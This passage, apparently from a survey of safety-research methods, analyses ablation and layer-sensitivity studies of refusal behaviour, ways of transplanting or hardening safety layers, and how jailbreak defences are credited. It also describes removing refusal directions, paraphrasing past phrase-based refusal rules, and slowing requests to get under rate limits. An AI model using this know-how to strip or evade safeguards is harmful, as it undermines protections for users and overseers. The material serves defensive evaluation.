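Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads and from factual sentences to general text. They calculated self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If removing a head takes away a direct contribution of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better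 without the head.

Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms of self-repair that don't involve a spare part taking over. The first is normalisation, in which the network divides its running total by a measure of the total's size before choosing a word. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division shrinks the remaining contributions less. This accounted for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they treat as a rough guide. The second involves later neurons that partly cancel the head's output. If a head adds x to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

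Self-repair complicates attribution in the same way as two filters that catch the same attacks, except that the overlapping parts are inside one model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured it in GPT-2-small on the name-completion task. Three "primary" heads help write the correct name, and earlier researchers had identified eight "backup" heads. The intact model scored the correct name 2.57 points above the wrong one, and removing all three primary heads changed that margin by only 0.28. Removing the primary and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

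Gong and colleagues' remedy is to remove the primary heads first and then measure how much this increases the effect of removing each other head. Ranking heads by this increase placed a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when ranking by the effect of removing each head alone. The result depended on which heads were removed first, as the figure was about 40%, worse than chance, when they started with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage.

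### Treating an ablation as a dose

Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant until the primary heads fail. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) instead propose that the components that seem to step in were already working against the removed one, and that removing it releases this opposition.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these accounts, so they varied the strength of the intervention. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether factual statements were true. Each statement had a partner with the same wording except for one detail, which made one of the two true and the other false. In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found a core of one or two neurons responsible for 53% to 57% of the verdict. If the core's output is a on a statement and a′ on its partner, replacing it with the value v gives a dose of

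λ = (2v − a − a′)/(a − a′).

At λ = +1 the core has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its partner's value, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between them and favours neither verdict. Every standard ablation is a point on this scale. In the invented refusal example, where a is 8 and a′ is 2, substituting the average over an equal mix of prompts gives a dose of 0, and substituting the output on a random prompt gives +1 or −1. Zero ablation gives −1.67, which overshoots the harmless value and inserts a stronger "harmless" signal than any harmless prompt produces. The data determine the dose, and the researcher may never learn what it was. With real neurons, mean ablation was neutral on average, but its dose exceeded 5 in absolute value for some pairs of statements.

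At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component r contributed to the correct verdict. They did this by giving r the value it took on the partner statement and recording how far the margin for the correct answer fell. Between λ = −1 and λ = +1, the results lay close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The intercept, own, is the component's contribution when the core favours neither verdict. The slope, γ, measures how strongly the component responds to the core's signal. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on, and one with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes it.

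One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has an intercept of about −1.79 and a slope of about −1.16. Its line gives these contributions:

| State of the core | λ | Neuron's contribution to the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +1 | −2.95 |
| Neutral | 0 | −1.79 |
| Partner's value | −1 | −0.63 |

Neutralising the core raises the neuron's contribution by 1.16. An ordinary ablation study would count this as self-repair, even though the neuron counts against the correct verdict in all three rows. It counts against the verdict less when the core's signal is weaker, as in Rushing and Nanda's example of subtraction.

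Of the 81 later components tested, which were neurons or similar directions in the weights, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Among the remaining 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the significance threshold. The proportion of counterweights may differ among other components, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

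To test whether the response was a straight line, which a significant slope doesn't show by itself, they fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict new measurements at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A slightly curved line explained more, so the straight line is an approximation. A component that stayed idle until the core failed would have given a flat stretch followed by a rise, but most of these components responded smoothly throughout.

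They also tested the name-completion circuit in GPT-2-small, where the idea of backup heads began. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line. All seven were counterweights, and earlier researchers had labelled five of them as backups. For those heads, the dose experiment is better evidence than a single removal, and it favours the explanation that they were already working in opposition before the removal over the explanation that they were a dormant reserve. It doesn't rule out other components that switch on only after a removal. Gong and colleagues' procedure is no less useful, because under either explanation the effect of removing a component depends on what else is missing.

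Nobody has yet shown that the dose account applies to safety behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues studied one true-or-false task and read the answer at a single word. They conjecture that standing counterweights may explain why refusals partly return after someone removes a "refusal direction", but they did not test this. Researchers could test it by giving a refusal component several doses and plotting the refusal rate at each.

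### When a removal cuts a shared path

Self-repair makes a component's direct contribution look smaller than it is. Switching a component off can also make it look more important than it is, if it contains part of something that the rest of the network uses.

In *Beyond receptive fields*, Tian (2026) studied networks that label each position in a 4,096-position stretch of DNA by which of two populations it came from. The first block uses only 9 positions at a time, and eight further blocks widen this window to 2,049. To measure how much the wider window helps, Tian removed the eight blocks from trained networks and also trained new networks without them.

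| Data | Accuracy lost by switching the blocks off | Accuracy lost by retraining without them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated DNA | 35.1 points | 4.2 points | 8.3 |
| Real human DNA | 29.2 points | 1.8 points | 16.1 |

A network trained from the start with a view of 9 positions does almost as well as one with the wide view. Switching the blocks off without retraining would therefore exaggerate how much the wide view matters.

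The normalisation layers inside the blocks explain this result. They rescale the network's activity using an average over the whole sequence, so every position receives a summary of all the others. That summary is very informative here because neighbouring positions usually have the same ancestry and a sequence often comes entirely from one population. Removing the eight blocks also removes their normalisation layers, which provided part of this summary. The remaining weights were fitted with those layers in place and cannot recover it. A network trained without the blocks learns to get the summary through its other normalisation layers.

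Any network might adapt to a missing part during training, so Tian needed to show that the shared path was responsible. For the control, Tian kept the task, data, architecture and seeds the same and changed only what the normalisation averaged over. The results are for simulated DNA at one level of difficulty.

| Normalisation | Summary of whole sequence available? | Lost by switching off | Lost by retraining | Ratio |
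|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 42.5 points | 37.4 points | 1.1 |
| Within each position | No | 43.7 points | 37.4 points | 1.2 |
| Constants fixed after training | No | 46.6 points | 36.9 points | 1.3 |
| Along the sequence | Yes | 41.7 points | 4.2 points | 9.8 |
| Along the sequence and across features | Yes | 41.0 points | 4.5 points | 9.1 |

The switch-off loss is 41 to 47 points in every row, so it cannot show which blocks the task requires and which a retrained network could do without. Ordinary adaptation explains ratios up to about 1.3, and the shared path explains most of the rest. The choice of replacement value does not affect the ratios, because each block adds its output to a running total, and removing the block leaves that total unchanged.

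In a second test, Tian removed fewer blocks and measured how much of the accuracy above chance remained as the two populations became harder to tell apart. With retraining, the share fell from 97% on the easiest data to 90% on the hardest. With the blocks only switched off, it fell from 79% to 28%, so the error also exaggerated how much more harder tasks rely on a wide view.

These ratios are specific to tasks with long runs of the same label. The 16.1 is also imprecise, because its denominator, the 1.8-point loss after retraining, had a standard deviation of about 1 point across three seeds. But the cause could arise in any system whose parts share something. In the earlier example, where one filter decodes disguised text for a second, switching off the first filter also stops the decoding, so the first gets credit for attacks that the second would have caught. Disabling only the first filter's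 ability to block, and leaving its decoding on, would give a fairer figure.

When a component inside a network carries a shared path, it is harder to remove the component and keep the path. Tian advises closing the path, in this case by normalising within each position, then training once more and repeating the ablation. If the conclusion changes, the original figure included the path's effect. Tian prefers retraining without the component when it carries such a path and retraining is feasible, though the retrained version needs its own settings and enough seeds. When removing a component removes nothing else, switching it off is still the right way to find out what the finished model relies on.

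## Layer-by-layer sensitivity analysis

Tian removed eight blocks of a network together, whereas layer-wise sensitivity analysis tests one layer at a time. Safety researchers often use this analysis to find out which layers matter, so that they can retrain only a few, attach a monitor in the right place or compress a model without damaging its refusals.

The models in this section are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and each layer adds two updates to that list:

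h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l).

Here h(l) is the list after layer l. The attention block produces a(l), which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block produces m(l), which processes each token separately. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and Llama-2-7B has 32.

Researchers test layers to answer three different questions, and a layer that matters for one may not matter for the others. They disturb the layers of a finished model to learn which ones its refusals depend on. They copy layers from a safer model into a less safe one to learn which weights account for the difference in safety. They apply a safety method at different layers to learn where it works best.

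### Scaling one layer at a time

*DataShield* (2026), a method for finding risky training data, uses a simple version of the first test. It multiplies the attention and feed-forward modules of one layer by 1 + γ, leaves every other layer alone and counts the prompts that the model refuses. It then repeats the count with 1 − γ and moves on to the next layer. If R(l, s) is the percentage of prompts refused when layer l is multiplied by s, the sensitivity of the layer is

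D(l, γ) = [R(l, 1 + γ) − R(l, 1 − γ)] / 2γ.

Plotting D against the layer number gives the sensitivity profile. *DataShield* uses two values of γ, 0.1 and 0.2, so each layer needs four runs through the prompts, and a 32-layer model needs 128. To save time, *DataShield* generates only the first 32 tokens of each answer and counts it as a refusal if it matches a pattern such as "I cannot" or "Sorry". This rule misses refusals in unusual wording and counts answers that apologise and then comply as refusals.

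The sign of D matters as well as its size. *SLDR* (2026), a defence against malicious fine-tuning, keeps the sign when it scores layers. Strengthening a layer produces more refusals if its score is positive and fewer if it is negative. A developer who ranked layers only by the size of their scores and strengthened the top five could therefore weaken some of the model's refusals.

Both methods count refusals of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "kill" in "kill time". A model typically refuses some of these prompts and answers others, so a small disturbance can change the count. In contrast, a well-trained model may refuse almost all plainly harmful prompts both before and after the disturbance. However, the resulting profile describes only over-refusal. A layer that makes a model refuse because of the word "kill" may do little against jailbreaks, so a complete analysis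 needs separate curves for over-refusal, attack success and general ability.

Repeating the analysis with different prompts is an easy way to check the result. *RAS* (2026) did this for a related profile, which tracks how closely the activity at each layer of a Llama model lines up with a direction associated with refusal. Across five sets of prompts, the alignment for unsafe prompts generally rose from the early to the middle layers and stayed high afterwards. The pattern was stable, but the values varied between sets, so a cutoff chosen on one set might not suit another.

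### Finite steps and gradients

The formula for D is a finite difference, because it compares two versions of the model that are a measurable step apart. As γ gets smaller, D approaches the gradient

G(l) = ∂R(l, s)/∂s at s = 1,

which is the slope of the response at the layer's normal strength. A count of refusals moves in whole prompts and has no useful slope, so the gradient version needs a smooth substitute, such as the log-odds that the answer begins with a refusal. Backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates gradients during training, can then give the slope for every layer in one backward pass per prompt. The finite difference takes two runs per layer.

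For a smooth response, the gap between D and G is roughly γ²/6 times the third derivative. D and G agree when the response is close to a straight line over the range tested, but they can differ greatly when the response has a threshold. The layers below are from an invented model that refuses 90% of the test prompts when every layer has its normal strength.

| Layer | Refusals at 0 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 | At 1.1 | At 1.2 | D, γ = 0.1 | D, γ = 0.2 |
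|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 89% | 91% | 92% | 10 | 80 |
| B | 70% | 86% | 88% | 92% | 94% | 20 | 20 |
| C | 20% | 80% | 88% | 88% | 80% | 0 | 0 |

With steps of 0.1, layer B looks twice as important as layer A, and a gradient would probably give the same ranking. With steps of 0.2, A looks four times as important as B, because refusals collapse once A falls below about 0.9. Layer C scores zero at both step sizes because strengthening and weakening it lower the refusal rate equally, and the score is the difference between the two rates. Yet removing C would cut refusals by 70 points. Publishing both refusal rates next to each score would reveal this problem.

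The right step size depends on the purpose of the analysis. Checking whether rounding errors from compression will damage refusals requires small steps, about the size of those errors. If the concern is an attacker deleting a layer, the relevant result is the one at s = 0, where the choice of replacement value discussed earlier also matters.

### Safety layers and general bottlenecks

A layer can score highly on refusals because the model needs it for everything. The usual remedy is to run the same test on harmless material and compare. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) does this for the changes that fine-tuning causes. Using linear CKA, a measure of similarity between two sets of activity, it calculates

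r(l) = (shift at layer l on harmful prompts) / (shift at layer l on harmless prompts).

A ratio near 1 suggests a general change, such as adapting to a new instruction format. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the ratio was highest in layers 20 to 26 and reached 2.27 at layer 23, so fine-tuning changed that layer's activity more than twice as much on harmful prompts. This rules out a purely general change, but it doesn't show that the change at layer 23 caused the loss of refusals. A direct test would be to restore that layer's original activity and check whether the refusals return.

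General ability can serve as the comparison instead. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, studied shortcuts that speed up a model by approximating its internal activity. They imitated the resulting errors with random noise and found the amount that damaged safety most. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the damage was quite specific to safety. One type of noise raised attack success from 1.34% to 56.73%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 7.84 to 7.91. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attack success rose from 0.19% to 69.23%, but perplexity also rose from 8.05 to 14.79, so some of the damage was general.

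To find out where the noise did harm, they applied it to longer and longer runs of layers. They concluded that the first four to seven layers, depending on the model, were the sensitive ones. As in a cumulative ablation, a layer's apparent effect in this test depends on which other layers already have noise. Position also makes early layers look more sensitive, because their errors pass through more layers and can grow on the way.

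### Copying layers from a safer model

Disturbing a model shows what it relies on, but some of that predates safety training. To isolate what safety training added, researchers can copy weights from a safety-trained model into a less safe related model and measure how much safer that model becomes. *Decoupled Alignment for Robust Plug-and-Play Adaptation* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses this copying as a repair method, called DAPA, for models that have stopped refusing harmful requests or never refused them.

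They compared copies of different parts in five models from the Llama-2 family. One of these parts was the "gate", a set of weights inside the feed-forward block that controls how much of the block's signal gets through. The table shows attack success rates, which are calculated from their defence success rates, on harmful questions asked without a jailbreak.

| Model | No copy | Gate only | Feed-forward | Attention | Both blocks |
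|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-Alpaca-2-7B | 17.97% | 12.50% | 7.03% | 16.80% | 4.90% |
| Llama-2-7B | 62.84% | 57.81% | 68.75% | 71.90% | 53.70% |
| Llama-2-13B | 62.50% | 53.91% | 44.53% | 59.00% | 41.10% |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2-13B | 29.69% | 14.84% | 11.72% | 20.10% | 7.40% |
| Redmond-Puffin-13B | 77.34% | 52.34% | 0% | 54.74% | 0% |

Copying the feed-forward weights gave a lower attack success rate than copying the attention weights in all five models. The number of weights copied can explain only part of this difference at most. The feed-forward blocks of these models contain about twice as many weights as the attention blocks, so copying them transfers more of the safer model. But copying the gate alone also beat copying attention every time, and the gate has only about two-thirds as many weights as the attention block. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), which compares a safety-trained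 model with its unaligned counterpart, also locates refusal behaviour in feed-forward layers and in the network's middle blocks.

The Llama-2-7B results are a reason not to divide the credit between the two kinds of block. Copying only the feed-forward blocks made this model 5.9 points less safe, and copying only the attention blocks made it 9.1 points less safe, but copying both made it 9.1 points safer. The interaction is +24 points, with a standard error of about 8 if each rate comes from 128 separate prompts. A likely reason is that the safer model's attention and feed-forward blocks adapted to each other during training, so each works poorly with the other model's blocks. The baseline of 62.84% needs some caution because it is not a possible share of the 128 prompts in the test set, and it may come from a different sample.

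The attack success rates also don't measure the loss of general ability. By Luo and colleagues' own measures, copying both blocks was the best choice for safety but the worst for general ability. It raised perplexity from 4.3–7.5 to 12.8–20.5 across the five models, whereas copying only the feed-forward weights hardly changed perplexity.

### Choosing the layer where a method acts

A developer can also skip the diagnosis and try a safety method at several layers. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called SAILS this way. SAILS uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a layer's activity into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. It finds features whose activity differs between safe and unsafe answers. It then trains a small add-on to the model, starting from the directions of those features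 instead of random values.

On a scale from 1 (complete refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request), Gemma-2-2B's answers scored 2.88 before any safety training and 1.56 with the ordinary version of the add-on, which has a random starting point.

| Layers that SAILS used | Harm score | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.27 | 95.4% |
| 15 | 1.22 | 95.4% |
| 20 | 1.21 | 96.2% |
| 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 1.17 | 96.8% |
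| All 26 | 1.38 | 92.4% |

The paper says that layers 15 and 20, each used alone, outperform layers 5 and 10, but the published results have no row for layer 10. The advantage over layer 5 is at most 0.06 on the harm scale, and there are no error bars or repeated training runs. In a test of 500 prompts, the difference between 95.4% and 96.2% would be four answers. These figures are stronger evidence for using a few layers instead of all of them than for any ranking of single layers.

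Layer 5 produced a gain of 0.29 points on its own, compared with 0.39 for all four layers together, even though Wang and colleagues' plot of the features made it look like a poor choice. Safe and unsafe answers were barely separated in layers 0 to 6 and almost completely separated in layers 15 to 23. Layers 15 and 20 produced gains of 0.34 and 0.35 on their own, so the three separate gains add up to 0.98, two and a half times the joint gain. The layers are largely interchangeable for this method, and dropping any one of the four would probably do little harm.

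Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result with all 26 layers to noise from layers that carry no safety information. The cause may instead be training settings that suited fewer layers. Retuning the settings for 26 layers would distinguish the two explanations.

The same paper includes a complete two-by-two test of the method's two parts: the informed starting point and an extra loss term that constrains the model's activity to the safety directions during training.

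| Starting point from features | Constraint | Harm score | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1.56 | 87.6% |
| Yes | No | 1.17 | 96.8% |
| No | Yes | 1.42 | 90.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.24 | 95.2% |

The constraint improves the score by 0.14 when added alone but worsens it by 0.07 when the starting point is already in place, an interaction of −0.21. Wang and colleagues left it out of their main experiments. They suggest keeping it where interpretability matters more than a small gain in safety, because it keeps the trained add-on closer to directions that people can inspect.

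Zhang and colleagues used a better comparison to test the choice of layers. They added noise during safety training so that the finished model would keep refusing when its activations were slightly wrong. They trained versions with noise in no layers, only the sensitive layers, only the other layers, and all layers. Noise in the sensitive layers greatly improved resistance to approximation errors, while noise in the other layers had little effect. Adding noise to all layers didn't make the model any safer than adding it to the sensitive layers alone, and it substantially raised perplexity. The sensitivity analysis therefore identified the right layers for this method.

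The amount of noise mattered too. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attack success under approximation errors was 61.84% without noise in training and 0.19% with noise at the level that had damaged the original model most. With training noise 10% stronger than that, the rate was 45.79%. A layer comparison at that strength might have made the sensitive layers look like a poor choice.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained linear probes to detect harmful exchanges from Claude Sonnet 4's internal activations. The probe that read every layer had an attack success rate of about 1.4% on roughly 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, and probes that read fewer layers were consistently worse. They set every probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so higher over-refusal doesn't explain the all-layer probe's advantage. Different layers evidently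 carry complementary signs of harm, or at least different errors that partly cancel out. The result isn't a reason to edit every layer, because editing a layer, unlike reading it, changes the model's computation.

### Why the best layer to edit may be somewhere else

Some years ago, researchers who edit facts in language models found that locating a fact in a layer did not necessarily tell them which layer to edit. They located facts with causal tracing, in which they corrupt a model's input, restore the original activity at one place, and measure how far this brings back the right answer. If restoring one layer brings back the answer, that layer seems to store the fact, which makes it the obvious place to edit.

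*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) checked whether edits work better where tracing finds a large effect. It predicted each edit's success from the layer number alone, then from the layer number and the tracing result. The tracing result explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. The relationship was weak even in the task where it was strongest, which gave the editing method the same corrupted input as the tracing. Editing five layers at once instead of one, to match the number of places that tracing restored, did not improve the agreement.

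In DAPA, a later study of safety, Luo and colleagues used causal tracing on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found the strongest effects in the middle layers, though a second analysis also pointed to the beginning of the network. To choose which layers to repair, they used delta debugging, a software-testing technique that repeatedly splits a set of changes and keeps a smaller part that still works. This search tested safety directly on a separate set of questions and selected layers 3 to 7 of Llama-2-7B's 32.

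Copying the gate weights of those layers gave an attack success rate of 57.81%, compared with 64.06% for the same number of layers in the middle, a difference of eight answers on 128 prompts. The searched layers also did better in the other four Llama-2 models, by 1.2 to 9.4 points. This agreement across five models makes the result more convincing, even though the models are related. Tracing helped choose the type of weights to copy, but a direct search found better layers to copy them into.

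The layer with the strongest signal may not be the best place to intervene. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measured how well a refusal direction separates two classes of prompts at each layer of a model, then intervened on that direction. Layer 10 did not have the best separation, but it was the only layer where interventions in both directions controlled refusals almost perfectly, and interventions there disturbed the model's other outputs least. The paper therefore treats layer 10 as the "genuine causal locus" of the refusal decision. The experiment shows that layer 10 is a good place to intervene, which is what the paper's next step required. It doesn't show that the decision originates there, because earlier layers could compute the decision and pass it through layer 10.

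### A fragility score for whole models

Researchers can also use perturbations to compare models. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, 2026) identifies candidate neurons for a behaviour from two forward passes per prompt, without backpropagation. The same passes give the FFN/Skip ratio, which compares the signal in the feed-forward blocks with the signal on the skip path. The skip path carries earlier results past those blocks unchanged. Unit 42, the research group at Liu's employer, Palo Alto Networks, reports that across 13 models this ratio explained 81% of the variation in how much a small, targeted change to the network altered safety behaviour.

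That is a correlation of 0.9, but it comes from only 13 models. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of variation explained would run from about 48% to 94%. They come from only four families, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Unit 42 proposes the ratio as a candidate safety fragility score that security teams could use to compare models before running any attacks. The evidence so far supports a narrower use. The ratio measures how much of the signal goes through the feed-forward blocks, and the fragility test disturbs those same blocks, so we would expect some relationship between them. A jailbreak doesn't change the weights and may bypass a model's refusals through a different mechanism. Before using the score in place of attacks, researchers would have to show that it predicts attack success on models that weren't used to develop it.

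In Liu's experiments on another behaviour, one intervention switched the language of the answer from English to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts, but it worked in only three of the 19 models tested. Those three met a set of conditions, including an FFN/Skip ratio between 0.3 and 1.1. The ratio may therefore be most useful for predicting which kind of intervention will work in a given model.

### When low sensitivity is the goal

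If two layers can each trigger a refusal without the other, both will look unimportant in a profile built one layer at a time, just as two filters that catch the same attacks do in a leave-one-out test. Self-repair can have the same effect. In either case, it would be wrong to conclude from a flat profile, as readers usually do, that these layers have little to do with safety. Some developers create this redundancy deliberately.

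Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, borrow the idea from engineering, where a fail-closed system stays locked when part of it breaks. In each round of training, they find a direction in the model's activity that carries refusal, block it and all the directions from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. They block the directions at every layer, so the redundancy is between directions rather than between single layers. It still creates the same problem for a sensitivity test.

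After ten rounds on Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions at once raised attack success on plain harmful prompts from 0% to 1%. For comparison, the researchers trained a version that blocked only the newest direction in each round and so could keep relying on the old ones. Removing that model's ten directions raised attack success from 0% to 97%. A researcher looking for the most sensitive directions would find them in the second model and might conclude that it had the stronger safety mechanism, even though it was easier to break.

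When added alone, five of the ten directions in each model could push compliance with harmless requests below 80%. Both models therefore had several directions that could cause refusals, and only the removal test showed that one model did not need them.

The removal test makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because training included this kind of removal. Performance on jailbreaks is a more independent check. The average success rate of six attacks on Llama-3-8B fell from 10.9% to 0.5%, while compliance with harmless prompts that sound harmful fell from 98% to 92%. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 1.6%.

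The 1% also leaves open what makes the model refuse once all ten directions are gone. Directions 6 to 10 were almost inactive on harmful prompts, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms that their search for directions cannot find. A flat sensitivity profile would look much the same in this model as in one that had never learned to refuse, so distinguishing them requires the intact model's attack success rate.

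## Whether a part's contribution holds in other contexts

As TERM's results showed, a part's contribution measured on one model may not carry over to another. The contribution can also change with other features of the test's context, including the wording of the prompts, the class of attack, the benchmark and the grader.

Let ASR(S | c) be the attack success rate in context c with exactly the modules in S. Module i's leave-one-out contribution in that context is

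L(i | c) = ASR(N without i | c) − ASR(N | c),

and the effect of moving from context c to context d is

L(i | d) − L(i | c).

This is an interaction in which the context takes the place of a second module, so its size depends on the scale, and measuring it takes more data than measuring a single contribution. It is not the same as a change in the whole system's score, ASR(N | d) − ASR(N | c), as these invented figures show.

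| | Original prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, undefended | 50% | 60% |
| Attack success, full method | 10% | 20% |
| Attack success without A | 35% | 25% |
| Attack success without B | 20% | 45% |
| Contribution of A | 25 points | 5 points |
| Contribution of B | 10 points | 25 points |

Paraphrasing doubles the full method's attack success rate, while the method's gain over the undefended model stays at 40 points. A's contribution falls by 20 points and B's rises by 15, which reverses their ranking. This change can't be inferred from either overall result, so testing the robustness of the full method alone isn't enough to credit the gain to individual modules. The ablated versions have to be tested in the same contexts. For k modules, this means testing k + 2 versions in each context, including the full method and the undefended model, but it requires no extra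 training.

### Contexts worth varying

| Context | What to change | What a change in a part's contribution can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Paraphrase the same requests | The part recognises phrases more than meaning |
| Language | Translate the requests | The part works mainly in the languages of its training data |
| Conversation length | Add harmless text or more messages | The part loses influence as the text grows |
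| Attack class | Use other kinds of attack | The part blocks only one route |
| Target model | Repeat the test on another model | The part relies on one model's abilities or weaknesses |
| Grader | Rescore the same answers | The part changes the style of answers more than their harm |

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) placed a safety instruction at the start of conversations with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The instruction's effect depended heavily on conversation length. It lowered attack success by 20 to 24 points against four fixed single-message attacks, but by only 3 and 5 points against two attacks that unfold over many messages. Those two attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time without the instruction, so their success rates could have fallen much further.

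Lowet and Kurzeja also inserted up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between the instruction and one type of attack. The instruction's benefit shrank as the text grew, until the model did worse with it than without it. Defences that acted on every token stayed effective. They gave the undefended model the same padding, which was essential because its defence success ranged from 36% to 53% depending on the amount. They suspect that the model attends less to a distant instruction. Putting the same text before the instruction would test this, since the conversation would be just as long but the instruction would be next to the attack.

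In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages. Contrary to what researchers expect, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. They warn that a jailbreak success rate combines the effects of several causes. For example, severe mistranslations accounted for some of their outliers. If a translation garbles a harmful request, a safety module may have little to block, and its contribution will look smaller for a reason unrelated to the module.

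One module in *Unified Defense for Large Language Models against Jailbreak and Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2025) was more useful against jailbreaks than against fine-tuning attacks. The module redirects the model's attention towards harmful content that a jailbreak disguises. Fine-tuning attacks retrain the model on harmful examples with explicit instructions, so the module mattered less there and slightly reduced how much information the model retained. The developers kept it so that one system could handle both kinds of attack.

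Differences between target models are easy to overstate. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested a defence called escape-deletion on 300 harmful requests. Attack success on Qwen2.5-7B was 34.0% with or without it, but on Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 21.7% to 12.3%. They conclude that this family of defences does nothing in their tests, which fits only the Qwen result. However, the results do not establish that the contribution differs between the models. If the runs with and without the defence are treated as separate samples, its contribution is 9.4 points on Llama (standard error 3.0) and zero on Qwen (standard error 3.9). The difference of 9.4 points has a standard error of 4.9, so its 95% confidence interval just includes zero.

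Changing the grader is the easiest test, because researchers can rescore answers they already have. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), verdicts from different language-model graders agreed only moderately, so an improvement under one grader might not hold under another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%. A module that taught a model to apologise before complying could therefore get credit for making it safer. Graders can also refuse to grade, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) calculates that counting those refusals as safe answers would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 points per defence. A grader's reliability may also depend on language, so *Lost in Refusal* (2026) examines one grader's readings separately for each language.

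### Refusal rules, budget controls and paraphrases

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tried to attribute protection to particular defences and then changed the wording of the attacks. The targets were small programs that imitate applications built on language models, with four levels of defence:

- no defences;
- refusal rules only, which return a fixed refusal when a prompt matches one of eight text patterns;
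- budget controls only, which cap the length of answers, restrict the choice of model and allow five requests per second;
- the full stack, which has both of these, authentication for the list of tools, and a filter for credentials and personal data.

An automated scanner sent 17 probes in several variations and counted findings, which are responses that reveal a vulnerability.

| Type of finding | No defences | Refusal rules | Budget controls | Full stack |
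|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unprotected access to tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leak of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

The refusal rules remove 15 findings when added alone, and the budget controls remove 34. But budget controls cannot recognise a jailbreak. Maiorano traced their success against jailbreaks to the rate limit. Earlier probes had used up the allowance, so the server rejected later ones whatever they contained. The limit also interrupted the probes for sensitive information before anything leaked. Of the 34 removals, 24 depended on how fast the test sent requests, and an attacker who waited between requests could have avoided the limit.

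The last six findings disappear only with the full stack. Maiorano concludes that closing this category requires the full stack, but that stack adds two parts at once, and no version had one without the other. These probes check for a tool list that anyone can open, so authentication is the likely explanation and might have been enough by itself, but the experiment cannot confirm this. It also cannot measure the interaction between refusal rules and budget controls, because no version had just those two.

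To test whether the refusal rules depend on wording, Maiorano had Gemini-2.5-Flash paraphrase each of 60 prompts five times while avoiding its trigger words. The rules blocked 20% of the original jailbreaks but only 5% of the paraphrases. For attempts to extract the system prompt, the rate fell from 25% to 0%. The rules evidently depend on particular phrases, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the 25% is two prompts out of eight, and the significance tests treat five paraphrases of one prompt as independent.

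Changing the set of prompts made more difference than paraphrasing them. In the first experiment, the rules stopped all six jailbreak probes, most of which used phrases the rules were written to detect. In the larger set, the rules stopped only four of 20 jailbreaks in their original wording.

Maiorano also reports that the budget controls were robust to paraphrasing. At full speed they blocked at least 98% of the prompts, again because of the rate limit. When the test sent requests slowly enough to stay within the limit, the controls blocked none of the 60 originals and none of the 300 paraphrases. This result is not evidence of robustness, because a contribution of zero cannot fall. The better argument is that a rate limit doesn't depend on the text, so rewording a prompt cannot affect it.

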